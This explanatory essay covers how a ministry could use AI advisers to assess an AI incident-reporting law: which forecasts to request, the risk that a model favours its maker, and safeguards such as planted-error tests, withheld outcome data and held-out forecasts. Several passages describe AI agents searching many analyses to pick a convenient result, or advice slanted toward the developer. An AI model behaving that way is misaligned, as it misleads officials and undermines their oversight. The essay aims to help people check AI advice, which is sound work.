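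Comparing countries with and without the law might not show whether it works. A developer that fixes a flaw after a European report will probably fix it for users everywhere, so harm could decrease just as much in countries without the law. The comparison would then find no effect even if the law worked well. An agent could write flawless code for this comparison, so an economist should approve the design first.

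The obvious forecasts to request are how many people AI incidents will seriously injure if the law passes and how many if it doesn't. Only the forecast for the outcome that occurs can be scored. Simply comparing the two would also be a misleading way to estimate the law's effect, as in the minimum-wage example, because legislatures are more likely to pass such a law after a year with many serious AI incidents.

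Forecasts about the steps in between are more useful. An official could ask the AI how many reports the regulator will receive in the first year, and what share will lead a developer to change its product within six months. If the AI expects 200 reports, with a tenth leading to changes, the government can see within about 18 months whether the law is working as predicted. These outcomes don't measure harm directly, but if almost no reports lead to changes, the law is unlikely to be preventing much harm.

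Predicting how firms will respond requires more judgment. Some might monitor their systems more closely to prevent incidents they would have to report, while others might monitor less so that they never learn of any. Their response would also depend on how the regulator uses the reports. English regulators use incident reports to assess hospitals' safety, according to *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015). If an AI regulator treated many reports as a sign of a dangerous company, honest developers would have a reason to report less.

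An AI could read the draft reporting requirement as a lawyer for a reluctant developer would and list every way to avoid reporting. This would be more useful than simulating companies, because simulated compliance officers might well share information too readily, as the simulated groups in Shao and colleagues' experiment did. A government lawyer can check each loophole against the text. Interviews and a pilot could then show which loopholes firms are likely to use.

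The value judgment remains even if all the estimates are right. Suppose the law would cost $20 million a year and prevent between 2 and 20 serious injuries, or $1 million to $10 million per injury. An AI can calculate this and show where the recommendation would change. It can't settle how much to spend on preventing an injury, or how much of users' privacy to give up so that investigators can read their conversations. *What would adults in the room know about AI risk* separates the questions that AI can answer well from those that people should answer. Even if a model could predict exactly how parliament would weigh privacy against safety, voters can hold only parliament responsible for the choice.

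### When the adviser's maker is the company under regulation

A government that asks a commercial model about the reporting law is consulting a product made by a company that would have to obey that law. This could bias the model's advice even if the company never instructs it to oppose regulation. Forethought notes that a builder's incentives can influence a tool through thousands of small design decisions. For example, staff who write example answers about policy to train the model may sincerely believe that reporting rules are a burden, and the model may learn to overestimate the costs of those rules.

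People also give advice that serves their own interests. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) urges policymakers to ensure that all scientists can use the best AI agents, which Google makes, and to let researchers choose them without complex procurement. The advice may be good, and the essay also calls for independent evaluations of agents. Readers can see who published it and take that into account. They are less likely to do so when the same view appears in an apparently neutral memo that a ministry commissioned from a model.

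It is uncertain how strongly models favour their makers' interests. In Grundl's contest, Opus 4.6 ranked its own system's work below OpenAI's, which is mildly reassuring. But ranking economic analyses is quite different from advising on a law that could cost the developer money.

A second opinion from a competitor's model helps only where the companies' interests differ. A small developer's model may point out that a law favours large companies, but all developers may prefer to file fewer reports. A better test is to give the model two versions of the same law, one regulating AI developers and the other chemical manufacturers, with identical costs and expected benefits. If the model consistently finds the AI version more burdensome, officials should discount its advice on AI law.

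Even a perfectly neutral model would depend on the regulated companies for evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that public databases contain only incidents that someone has publicly reported or voluntarily submitted, while developers have much fuller records and can examine their own systems. An AI adviser that sees only a company's summary of an incident may accurately repeat a misleading account. The regulator therefore needs the power to inspect a random sample of the original records.

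Companies that can afford to build the best research tools may not have the best incentives. Forethought suggests that organisations with less money but better incentives could focus on testing the tools and publishing the results. It also recommends records that outsiders can inspect, because a tool that people already trust may recommend itself over better tools.

### Safeguards that a ministry could use

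Carlsmith suggests testing review methods on research that contains deliberate errors, as do Bowkis and colleagues. A ministry could adapt this by having someone insert ten errors, such as a misquoted law or a wrong denominator, into an AI-written memo before it goes to reviewers. If the reviewers find eight of the ten inserted errors (80%) and 12 genuine ones, the memo probably had about 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 genuine errors, so about three remain.

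That estimate is probably too low. It is accurate only if the genuine errors are as easy to find as the planted ones, but training tends to leave an AI with the errors that reviewers miss. The test is more realistic if the planted errors are copies of real ones that earlier reviewers overlooked.

Preregistration limits an agent's freedom to search for a convenient result, but AI agents need a stricter version. A human team may need months to try many analyses of an existing dataset, but an agent could try hundreds in an afternoon and then "preregister" the one it prefers. The ministry should therefore withhold the outcome data until the agent has submitted its plan. The immigration experiment is also a reason to have someone other than the agent write the rule for what counts as support.

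Using several models helps less than it seems to, because they may make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each answer one question in five wrongly. If their errors are unrelated, all three are wrong on only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of questions. But if all three rely on the same mistaken study for 15% of the questions, they are all wrong on at least 15%, nearly 19 times as often. Bowkis and colleagues warn that shared training data and methods make such shared errors likely. Officials can still use disagreements between models to decide what to check first.

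Officials can learn which AI systems to trust by scoring their forecasts once the outcomes are known. Every AI-written memo could include five forecasts that resolve within a year, along with the name and version of the model that made them. But companies replace their models every few months, so by the time a model has a good record, officials may be using its successor.

Governments can test models on results that no model can have seen in training, because they often hold statistics and completed evaluations that they haven't yet published. A ministry could keep a few dozen of these results for testing and ask each new model to predict them before relying on its advice. It would have to run the tests on its own secure computers, or at least ensure that the developer couldn't keep the questions, and replace each result once it became public.

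All these safeguards need people who can recognise a bad analysis. Zhang argues that someone who never does a task can't reliably verify that an AI did it correctly. This claim is too strong for simple checks, such as whether a cited book exists, but it is plausible for judging whether two regions are comparable. Ministries would therefore need to keep some analysts doing whole projects by hand. They would also need to commission no more memos than their reviewers can check. If checking a memo properly takes two days, ten reviewers who each work 200 days a year can check 1,000 memos a year.
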